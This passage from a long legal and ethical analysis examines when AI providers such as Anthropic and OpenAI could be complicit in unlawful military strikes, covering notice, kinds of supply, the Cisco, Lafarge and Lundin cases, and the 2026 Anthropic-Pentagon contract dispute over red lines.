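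Once the provider has notice, the legal result depends on what it does next. Delivering a new version, fixing a fault or extending the contract would be new help. If it does none of these, the model keeps working without its help, and a provider that can't shut a model down commits no crime by leaving it running. Morally, it should still try to stop the strikes by complaining to the integrator and the military, refusing to supply further versions and saying publicly what it lawfully can.

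The provider may find it hard to confirm the notice. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a potential threat to their access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled fearing that the software might refuse a request during the next such operation and leave Americans at risk. His worry was reasonable, but if a customer treats questions about past use as a threat to future use, its suppliers will probably ask fewer such questions.

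The military itself may not know whether it used AI in a particular strike. A US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Al-Rawi died before Claude reached classified networks, so the case involves other software. If this is also true of newer systems, notice will nearly always concern a unit's general practice rather than a provider's role in a particular death.

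*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that AI can make commanders easier to hold to account because a system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which a person under stress can't do reliably. Software can do this, but the records are useful only if the military keeps them and is willing to search them. If a provider asks about a unit with a credible record of crimes and is told that nobody can know, that answer does not clear the provider. If it delivers the next version anyway, it is at least reckless, and if it knows that the unit uses the model to find targets every day, a court could fairly infer knowledge.

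### A model adapted with the provider's engineers

The best public evidence of adaptation is in more than 400 pages of 2025 contract papers that The Intercept obtained. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts provide for information sharing in both directions. According to DefenseScoop, a defence official said the contracts would let the department draw on the companies' "technology and talent", so the Pentagon was paying for people as well as software.

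A document that OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft went further, listing the testing, evaluation and refinement of OpenAI's "Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among the work OpenAI had to deliver. The Intercept found the same heading in the contract of 27 February 2026, with all the text beneath it blacked out. OpenAI has also worked on a weapon system more openly. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that defend against drones.

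Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her claim that they work closely together, but don't show that any provider's engineers have adapted a language model to select human targets, because the redactions hide what the problem sets are. OpenAI responded that its agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits wouldn't stop an engineer from improving a model that suggests targets to an officer.

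Without notice, even a provider that did that would not be legally complicit, since helping an army find lawful targets is not a crime. Its contribution to whatever follows would still be large. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that many states think design decisions, such as the choice of training data and the method of classifying objects, affect whether a military can use a system lawfully. If engineers train a model to recognise barracks but never test it on schools beside barracks, they help to cause the mistakes that follow, and they can be morally to blame for them even if nobody commits a war crime. The article also warns states against trusting their suppliers too much, and the army keeps its own duty to check.

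Notice matters most here, and the provider may not need to get it from the UN. Engineers who sit with a targeting unit could be the first outsiders to see what it is doing. Once the people directing the work know that the unit is killing families, every further week of adaptation is knowing and probably substantial help.

### The eight results

The table applies to a provider that has notice and continues to help, whether by publishing a better model, keeping the account open, delivering a new version or leaving its engineers in place. The knowledge test comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal and the purpose test from Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute.

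| Kind of supply | Credible notice? | Knowledge test | Purpose test | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No | Not complicit | Not complicit | Little or no blame |
| Open weights | Yes | Probably not complicit | Not complicit | Some blame, which the benefit to other users may outweigh |
| Commercial access | No | Not complicit | Not complicit | Little blame, unless it ignored warning signs |
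| Commercial access | Yes | Complicit if the help was substantial | Not complicit | Serious blame |
| Government version | No | Not complicit | Not complicit | Some blame if it could have found out |
| Government version | Yes | Complicit if later deliveries helped substantially | Normally not complicit | Serious blame |
| Adapted model | No | Not complicit | Not complicit | Blame for poor testing or missed warning signs |
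| Adapted model | Yes | Complicit | Complicit if the engineers adapt it to the unlawful targets | The gravest blame, possibly as a co-principal |

The two legal tests give different results for commercial access and government versions after notice, because these suppliers know about the crimes but would supply the same product to a unit that committed none. For engineers on an adapted model, whether the tests differ depends on the work they do. If they make all of the unit's searches faster, they may know that this will help to kill families without intending it to. If an officer gives them a list of family homes that the model failed to find and they correct the fault, they intend to assist the killings.

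Even where the purpose test gives "not complicit", a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could use Article 25(3)(d) instead, because the unit has a common plan to kill civilians. If the attacks were careless breaches rather than war crimes, every entry in the two legal columns would become "not complicit", and the moral judgements would be milder but would remain.

Law and morality differ most before the provider has notice. The criminal tests depend on what the provider knew, whereas Lepora and Goodin also count what it could and should have found out, which varies with the kind of supply. A publisher of open weights can find out very little about the people who download them, while engineers in the targeting room can find out a great deal.

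The number of strikes a supplier has knowingly helped with also depends on when it provides that help. Suppose the UN publishes the unit's records on 1 March, and the unit carries out ten more unlawful strikes a month until the end of August, 60 in all. A cloud company that leaves the account open has knowingly served the unit during all 60. If the provider of a government version delivers nothing until an update on 1 June, only the 30 later strikes can count against it. A publisher of open weights that releases a new version on 1 August could have helped with at most ten, if the unit switches to it at once. Engineers who walk out on 1 March have knowingly helped with none, although their earlier work still helps the unit.

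So the supplier that could most easily stop has the greatest legal exposure, and a company could reduce its exposure by delivering a model it can't withdraw.

### Is a model like electricity?

A provider could object that all four kinds of supply are too general to make it complicit. Armies use electricity and word processors to issue orders, and nobody prosecutes the power company or Microsoft when an order is unlawful. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* comes close to this view when it says that Claude summarises information but can't pull a trigger. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes AI as a set of general-purpose technologies whose effects come from integration with data and other systems, which gives the objection some unintended support because the integrator and the army do most of that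 integration.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the comparison. AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, an interview with her, opens with the observation that AI companies now develop new technology for military use as well as selling it. On this view, a provider that builds a military version has made decisions about a military product. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the very idea of special safeguards for national security was worrying because it leaves private companies to decide matters in war that are a state's responsibility. She also argues that the models are too unreliable for targeting, and that the people who design them and the people who deploy them despite knowing this are therefore accountable.

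Her first point is persuasive for Claude Gov and for OpenAI's mission models, if the signed contract still provides for them. As far as anyone has shown, it doesn't apply to the Israeli purchases, because the military bought those models through an ordinary cloud platform. Her argument that the systems are unreliable is harder to assess. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that these systems have a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent, which she compared to indiscriminate targeting. But accuracy depends heavily on the task, and we can't tell from a figure for unnamed systems how often Claude was wrong in Maven.

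Some of the proposed differences between a model and ordinary infrastructure are weak. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that AI is not neutral because its design reflects the assumptions and incentives of the institutions behind it. The same is true of a road network, but that doesn't make the engineers who built the roads complicit in what an army does on them. Military dependence doesn't distinguish a model from infrastructure either, since a headquarters could manage without Claude more easily than without electricity. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) says that many military AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from their suppliers. This distinguishes them from rifles, but office software gets updates too.

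A better reason is that a model can supply the content of the decision, such as the address an analyst reads, while electricity only lights the screen. Khlaaf said in Gizmodo's *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks*, "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions." A model can introduce a wrong house number that nobody typed, whereas a wrong number entered by a typist is the typist's mistake.

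The provider also decides which requests its model should refuse, and for whom. Anthropic let military partners do things that it forbade to the public, while a power company has no comparable choice about how its customers use electricity. The Pentagon doesn't treat AI companies like utilities in this respect. In June 2026 Michael said they had a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was worried about other people turning the models into weapons, but a company that has to consider that risk can also consider how its own customers might misuse them.

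The kinds of supply also differ in how much cutting them off harms others. A power company that disconnects a city to stop one military unit also cuts power to the hospitals. An AI provider that closes one unit's account, or refuses it the next version, does little harm to anyone else. Open weights are an exception, because a company can withhold them from the unit only by withholding them from everybody.

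The comparison with electricity therefore works fairly well for open weights, and for commercial access before notice, when the supplier treats the army like any other customer. It is weaker for a government version and fails for a model that engineers have adapted to targeting. Supplying electricity is not always neutral either. An electrician who runs a new line to a building after learning that the customer tortures prisoners there with electric shocks cannot defend the work by saying that everyone needs electricity.

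## Who can be held liable, and in which courts

A provider that knowingly helps a military unit kill officers' families may be complicit in the killings even if no court can try it. A court needs authority over the place or the people involved, and a law that covers this kind of defendant. Someone also has to bring the case. In a criminal court, a prosecutor normally does this and seeks punishment, while in a civil court the victims sue for compensation.

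### Companies, executives and engineers

Prosecutors and victims could pursue the provider, the integrator or the people who work for either. An integrator such as Palantir is closer to the strike than the provider, because it runs the system on which officers choose targets, and its records would probably give a court more evidence.

Countries differ on whether a company can commit a crime. Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. French law requires that a governing body or representative acted on the company's behalf. Swedish courts convict only people, but they can fine a company or confiscate its profits.

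The liability of an executive or engineer depends on what that person did and knew. An engineer who corrects a model so that it finds family homes can't use a manager's instructions as an excuse, because the Rome Statute excuses obedience only where the law obliged the person to obey, and employees can resign. The Statute also makes civilian superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to act when they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. This might cover a chief executive who ignores a report that engineers are working from an unlawful target list, if judges accept that the engineers' assistance counts as a subordinate's crime.

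| Court | Can it try the company? | Can it try executives and engineers? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | No | Yes | Limited authority over Americans |
| US criminal courts | Yes | Yes | The Justice Department has to bring the case |
| US civil courts | Perhaps, under state law | Perhaps, under state law | Few rights to sue, contractor defences, secrecy |
| French criminal courts | Yes | Yes | A link with France, access to evidence |
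| Swedish criminal courts | Fines and confiscation only | Yes | A link with Sweden, access to evidence |

### Why the International Criminal Court cannot try a company

A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could charge Anthropic's executives but not Anthropic itself, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the court jurisdiction only over "natural persons", which means human beings. France proposed adding companies at the 1998 conference that drafted the Statute. This was difficult because the court is supposed to step in only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and many countries had no criminal liability for companies at the time, so they could never have tried a company first. The delegates ran out of time to settle the matter.

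The International Criminal Court can normally try only crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's national. The United States, Iran and Israel are not members. The court therefore cannot try an American executive over the Minab strike unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case, a referral the United States could veto. It could try a British engineer at the same company, because Britain is a member.

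Gaza is different because Palestine has joined the International Criminal Court, which gives the court jurisdiction over crimes committed there. *Bombshell filings demand Trump be prosecuted over alleged involvement in war crimes* (Willis, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the human rights organisation DAWN asked the court to prosecute President Trump and three members of his cabinet for aiding and abetting crimes through American assistance to Israel. The prosecutor doesn't have to act on such requests, but the court's jurisdiction would also cover an American executive whose company knowingly helped with crimes in Gaza.

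### Cisco v. Doe

Foreign victims could once also try to sue under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a tort, or civil wrong, "committed in violation of the law of nations". The U.S. Supreme Court closed that route for nearly everyone in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026.

The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999. In 2011 they sued Cisco, a Californian technology company, and two of its executives. They alleged that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a surveillance system called Golden Shield to track down believers, but that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. They also alleged that Cisco promised in its marketing to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, that its engineers designed software that identified believers from their patterns of internet use,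 and that staff in San Jose kept upgrading it.

Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quotes a brief in which the plaintiffs said that officers cited information from Golden Shield while torturing them. A district court dismissed the case in 2014 and an appeals court revived it in 2023, but it never reached trial, so these claims are untested. If they are true, Cisco won in the Supreme Court despite being in much the same position as a provider whose engineers adapt a model to an unlawful purpose, which is the clearest case of complicity among the four kinds of supply.

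The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett started from the premise that the 1789 statute defines which cases federal courts can hear but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had allowed judges to create such rights only when a norm was precise and universally accepted and creating them seemed prudent.

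Barrett reasoned that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. Under the Court's more recent decisions, judges must not create one if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want a remedy. Such a reason always exists in suits over international law, because they can interfere with foreign policy, so the suitable cases were "a null set". The ruling left alone only the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conducts (guarantees of safe passage). Since judges can't create a right to sue torturers, they also can't create one to sue people who help them.

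The second holding, by eight votes to one, was that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 doesn't cover accomplices. An American plaintiff had sued the two executives under this law, which allows a claim against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The majority reasoned that the law never mentions aiding and abetting, and that "subjects" implies a more direct connection with the victim. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but objected to any suggestion that Congress must use the exact words "aiding and abetting" to cover accomplices.

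Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points. She argued that if judges can recognise claims for piracy, they should be able to recognise claims for torture, which is just as universally condemned. She cited opinions from 1792 in which Thomas Jefferson and the attorney general accepted that foreigners could sue Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French territory, even though this was not one of the three classic wrongs. She would have judged the risk to foreign policy case by case. The US government had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. The courts had not been overrun with such suits either. One study counted only 300 by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded.

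Sotomayor's reply on foreign policy is convincing in the Cisco case but would have helped an Iranian family much less, because a judge in their case would have had to decide whether American forces had committed crimes in a war the president was still fighting. Earlier rulings had already excluded foreign companies and most conduct abroad, which left mainly cases about work that American companies had done at home. AI providers usually do their work at home, so the Cisco ruling protects them more than it protects most other companies.

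The American military contractor CACI soon benefited from *Cisco*. CACI had supplied interrogators for the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and in 2024 a jury ordered it to pay three former detainees $14 million each. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them, says theirs was the only lawsuit by torture victims of the post-2001 wars to reach trial. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, but in August the Fourth Circuit reversed it because of *Cisco* and ordered the case dismissed (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026). The judges did not accept the plaintiffs' argument that the company's conduct was comparable to piracy.

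### What remains in American courts

Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, thinks the ruling "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to help repressive governments. EarthRights, which campaigns on such cases, replies that the ruling does not categorically bar corporate liability. EarthRights is right about the law, since victims can still try to sue under state law, foreign law and a few other federal statutes. But each of these routes has serious obstacles, so Scheffer is probably closer on the practical effect for victims of an air strike.

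State tort law is the most promising route. The Falun Gong plaintiffs also sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and in September they asked the appeals court to let those claims continue in federal court. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that *Cisco* removed a federal right to sue but did not affect rights under state law. If the court refuses, the plaintiffs could still turn to California's state courts. An Iranian family could likewise sue a Californian AI company there for wrongful death, although the company would argue that another country's law should apply.

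The company could then argue that it only did what the government asked. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a former soldier sued a contractor whose subcontractor had employed a Taliban operative at an American base in Afghanistan. The operative's suicide bomb killed five people and left the soldier permanently disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's allegedly careless supervision, so working in a war zone isn't a defence in itself.

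For equipment, the Court described an older three-part test. A supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved. The defence generally does not cover a "stock model". A family could therefore argue that an ordinary commercial model had a defect the Pentagon never asked for, such as inventing addresses. They would have a weaker case over the model's failure to refuse a targeting request if the Pentagon had specified that it should not refuse such requests and the provider had warned of the danger. They could hardly sue over the choice of target, because the military makes that decision.

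A warning that protects a provider in a civil case could also help a prosecutor prove what the provider knew, especially if the provider warned that a unit was ignoring the model's mistakes.

The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole suit as a result, before deciding who is liable. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had planned the flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the case by six votes to five, because even the company's defence might have revealed secrets. A suit over Claude's part in a classified targeting system would risk dismissal for the same reason.

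### The War Crimes Act

Criminal law avoids the problem in *Cisco*, because Congress has already created the offence. The War Crimes Act of 1996 covers certain war crimes anywhere in the world if the offender or victim is American and, since 2023, also if the offender is present in the United States. A general statute punishes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if they had committed it. Prosecutors could use the two statutes together against a provider, an executive or an engineer. They would have to prove that someone committed the war crime, but wouldn't have to convict that person first.

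The Act covers only some violations of the laws of war. These are grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as wilful killing, and violations of some older rules, including one against bombarding undefended buildings. Minab may therefore fall outside the Act, while the deliberate killing of officers' families would be a much stronger basis for a charge.

American law is also unclear about suppliers who know of a crime but don't care whether it succeeds. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people who actively take part in a crime with full advance knowledge of it intend to assist it. The Court left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what the gun is for. A provider that keeps an ordinary account open resembles the shop owner, while engineers who work on the unlawful targets are active participants.

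Victims cannot start a prosecution under the US War Crimes Act. A senior Justice Department official must certify that the prosecution is in the public interest, and the department works for the president who ordered the war. The department first brought charges under the Act in December 2023, against four men on the Russian side who had allegedly tortured an American in Ukraine. There is no time limit if the victim died, so a later administration could prosecute, but a president can issue pardons before leaving office. A prosecution of the present government's suppliers is very unlikely while that government regards its strikes as lawful.

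### Lafarge in Paris

European courts have gone further against companies. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism, according to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). In 2013 and 2014 the company had paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham to keep its plant in northern Syria running.

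| Convicted | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Lafarge | None | €1.125 million, plus €4.57 million for breaching sanctions, owed jointly with the four executives |
| Bruno Lafont, former chief executive | 6 years | €225,000 |
| Christian Herrault, his former deputy | 5 years | €225,000 |
| Bruno Pescheux, former executive of the Syrian subsidiary | 5 years | €225,000 |
| Frédéric Jolibois, former executive of the Syrian subsidiary | 3 years, 2 of them suspended | €80,000 |
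| Intermediaries and plant security officers | 18 months to 7 years | €20,000 to €225,000 |

Lafont and Herrault went to prison straight from the hearing, and their lawyers said they would appeal. One of the less senior defendants received a longer sentence than the chief executive, so a court might hold engineers liable as well as top executives.

The court's reasoning about knowledge is the most useful part of the judgment for an AI provider. Kiefer and Lavite (2026) report in *An unprecedented verdict* that the judges found the defendants fully aware that the groups would spend at least some of the money on terrorism. That was enough to prove intent, even though the executives wanted only profit. The judges inferred Lafont's knowledge from his role, because he alone could decide to close the plant and he directly supervised the deputy who negotiated the payments. They also rejected Lafarge's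 attempt to blame its Syrian subsidiary, because the parent company controlled the subsidiary. Kiefer and Lavite work for organisations involved in the case, but JusticeInfo's independent account describes similar reasoning.

A provider couldn't avoid liability simply by selling to the military through a subsidiary it controls. Selling through an independent integrator is different, since the provider doesn't run it. The inference about Lafont also depended on decisions that only he could make, and a chief executive doesn't learn how the customer uses the model just by approving a military contract.

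Financing terrorism is easier to prove than complicity in a war crime, because a French prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly funded terrorism but does not have to connect the money to a particular attack. No equivalent offence covers supplying software to an army that commits war crimes.

A separate investigation into Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity, offers a closer comparison with AI. It was still open at the time of the verdict. France's highest court had allowed it to continue in 2021, holding that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose can be complicity, even if the motive is commercial. This reasoning might apply to a provider that knowingly served a unit devoted to killing civilians, but it would not automatically apply to the Pentagon's other suppliers.

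### Lundin in Stockholm

Some countries also claim universal jurisdiction, the power to try the gravest international crimes wherever they happened and whatever the nationality of the people involved. In practice, most require some connection to the country, such as the suspect's presence there. The long trial over Lundin Oil's operations in what is now South Sudan tests how far this power extends to a company's leaders.

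Ian Lundin, the company's former chairman, and Alexandre Schneiter, a former chief executive, are charged with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. Swedish prosecutors say the two men asked Sudan's government to make its forces responsible for security around the company's oil operations. They allege that the men understood this would mean unlawful attacks on civilians, or were indifferent to that. Both deny it. Schneiter is Swiss and lives abroad, but Sweden's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the case had enough connection with Sweden to be tried there. A lawyer interviewed in Chang's *Lundin Oil Case* (2026) explains the court's authority the same way.

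The Lundin trial lasted 243 days (Stenlund, *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*, 2026). Judgment was due on 3 December 2026, but the court needed more time to write it and moved the date to 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). One defence lawyer said that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026). Prosecutors also want to confiscate 2.38 billion kronor from the company, now called Orrön Energy, which disputes the claim (Orrön Energy, *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat*, 2023).

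The allegation of indifference matters for AI companies because Swedish law sets a lower standard than the knowledge that the Yugoslavia tribunal required. It treats a person as intending a result if they saw a risk of it and were indifferent to whether it happened. A conviction on this basis would suggest that executives can be guilty without being certain of their partner's crimes. An acquittal could mean only that the prosecutors failed to prove the facts of this case. Whatever the verdict, the comparison with AI providers is imperfect because the defendants allegedly asked for the army's protection, whereas a provider usually responds to what an army wants to buy.

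An American AI executive charged in a European court would have much more difficulty claiming immunity than American officials, who could claim it for their official acts. But the court would still have to find that American forces had committed a crime, probably without American evidence. Political pressure can also limit such prosecutions. In 2003 Belgium sharply narrowed its universal jurisdiction law after the United States threatened to stop sending officials to NATO meetings in Brussels.

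### Complaints against AI providers

Nobody appears to have sued or prosecuted an AI provider over military use of its AI. The organisations that accuse the Pentagon of using Claude in war crimes made their argument in a lawsuit Anthropic itself brought, first in March 2026 and again in June. Abolitionist Law Center (2026), one of those organisations, says any decision should emphasise that humanitarian law binds both Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the brief is not a claim against the company, and the court doesn't have to decide whether anyone committed a war crime.

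The closest thing to a complaint concerns Microsoft, which supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced in December that a coalition had sent the company and its leadership a second warning about its likely contributions to violations of international law. A warning letter has no legal force of its own, but it could later help prove what the executives knew.

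### If no court ever hears the case

The absence of a conviction is weak evidence that a provider was not complicit. In *Cisco*, the clearest example, the Supreme Court decided who could sue and never considered whether the company had helped to torture anyone. Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting. If Congress had passed a different statute, the same conduct might have led to a large judgment.

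Weak enforcement does not show that a company escaped a punishment it deserved. Trials also protect defendants, who can challenge documents and question witnesses. Cisco never faced a jury over the allegations, so it had no chance to disprove them there. The public should treat them as serious accusations rather than findings, and the same applies to claims about Claude in Iran.

Weak enforcement changes companies' incentives. Some suits under the 1789 Alien Tort Statute ended in settlements worth millions of dollars, and according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, the threat of such claims arguably influenced how companies behaved. With that threat largely gone, American providers have less reason to fear lawsuits from their customers' victims, and their conduct depends more on the limits they accept voluntarily.

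The risk of prosecution could return years later. The Lafarge executives were convicted about twelve years after the last payments, and the Stockholm judgment will come more than twenty-three years after the events. An engineer who adapts a targeting model in 2026 could still be working when the military releases its records, perhaps in a country whose prosecutors want to examine those records.

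## Red lines in military contracts

American courts will rarely hear a claim from the victims of an air strike, so most limits on a provider have to come from its own contracts. A red line is a use that the provider refuses to allow, whatever the customer offers or orders. In 2026 Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's classified networks because it insisted on two red lines, though an officer could have used Claude in ordering an unlawful killing without crossing either of them.

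### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon began arguing in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make the model available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that Claude's training and testing gave no reason to think it was safe for either use. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law.

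On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would treat it as a danger to the country and label it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to meet national security needs.

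Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His formal letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived on 4 March. Michael wrote to Amodei that day that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

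Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The statute before her lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no real basis for believing Anthropic would do this. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. She held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

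On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority read the 2018 law at issue as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition doesn't require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

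Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings are compatible, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But in practice Anthropic remains excluded. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.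 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What other providers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract language that allows the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The company nevertheless names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Two of these are almost the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI says its contract protects them better.

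The wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker than the names of its red lines suggest. Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. Under OpenAI's contract, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause has no effect where none of these requires human control. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a ban, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

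OpenAI says the contract ties the military to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The contract's published text gives OpenAI little support. It gives a date for only one document, the directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for a requirement to test such systems. The sentence about human control has no date, so a court could easily read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time. The surveillance terms are firmer. In March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers.

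OpenAI also relies on technical controls: it says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters, and involves security-cleared staff. If the signed contract guarantees all of this, OpenAI can enforce its limits in ways that Anthropic could not, but the government blacked out the oversight section before releasing the document. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was a rival who had just lost the business. Even a perfect filter for autonomous weapons would not block other kinds of requests, such as an officer asking for a family's address.

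Google's terms are less well documented. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a repost of a story by Japan's Kyodo news agency, reports that the military may use Gemini for lawful purposes on classified missions, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Google had not published the details. xAI and the other companies with classified-network agreements presumably accepted "any lawful use" too, since Hegseth's instruction covers every AI contract.

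A provider's standard terms may also have little effect in a government contract. Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to suspend theirs in contracts with the Israeli government, according to Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026).

### Killings that cross no red line

There are good reasons to limit autonomous weapons. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists who supported Anthropic in court argued that such weapons shift responsibility from people to machines (Santa Clara University, *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*) and that judging whether an attack is proportionate takes prudence as well as pattern recognition (Zeale, *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company’s suit against government*). But a provider can still be complicit under such a limit, because complicity means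 knowingly contributing to an unlawful killing, including one that a person orders.

| Use of the model | Does it cross Anthropic's red lines? | Could a provider that knows about it be complicit? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts find a radar station and an officer orders a lawful strike | No | No |
| A commander has staff find officers' families and kill them | No | Yes |
| Officers approve a list unread, knowing that some of the targets are civilians | No | Yes, where recklessness is enough for a war crime |
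| Analysts search the intercepted calls of a whole foreign population to choose people for unlawful strikes | No | Yes |
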